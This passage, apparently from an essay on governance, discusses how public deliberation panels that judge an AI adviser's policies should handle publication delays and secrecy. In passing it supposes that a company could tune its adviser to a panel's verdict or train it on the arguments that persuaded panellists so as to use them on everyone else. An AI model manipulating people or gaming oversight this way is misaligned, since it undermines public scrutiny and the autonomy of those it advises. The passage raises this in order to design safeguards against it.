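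Delaying publication stops the company from adjusting its adviser to a verdict while the panel is still working. But critics have to wait too, and by the time they find a mistake, the policy may have affected thousands of families. The delay also only postpones the problem, because a company could later learn from the published record which arguments persuaded people living without AI, and train its adviser to use them on everyone else. Organisers would have to retire each question once its verdict was public.

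The most cautious organisers would tell the company only whether a policy passed, and never publish the votes or the reasons. The public could not then check the verdict, and would have to trust either the organisers or an independent auditor who had inspected the full record. By contrast, when the Irish assembly removed its seven wrongly recruited members, anyone could compare seven votes with the published margins and see which results were in doubt.

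How much secrecy is acceptable depends on the panel's purpose. If it serves only as a comparison group, it can keep its results sealed for a year or more, because no decision has to wait for them. But a panel whose verdicts bind a government or a company owes the people affected an immediate explanation, even though the developer can learn from it too.
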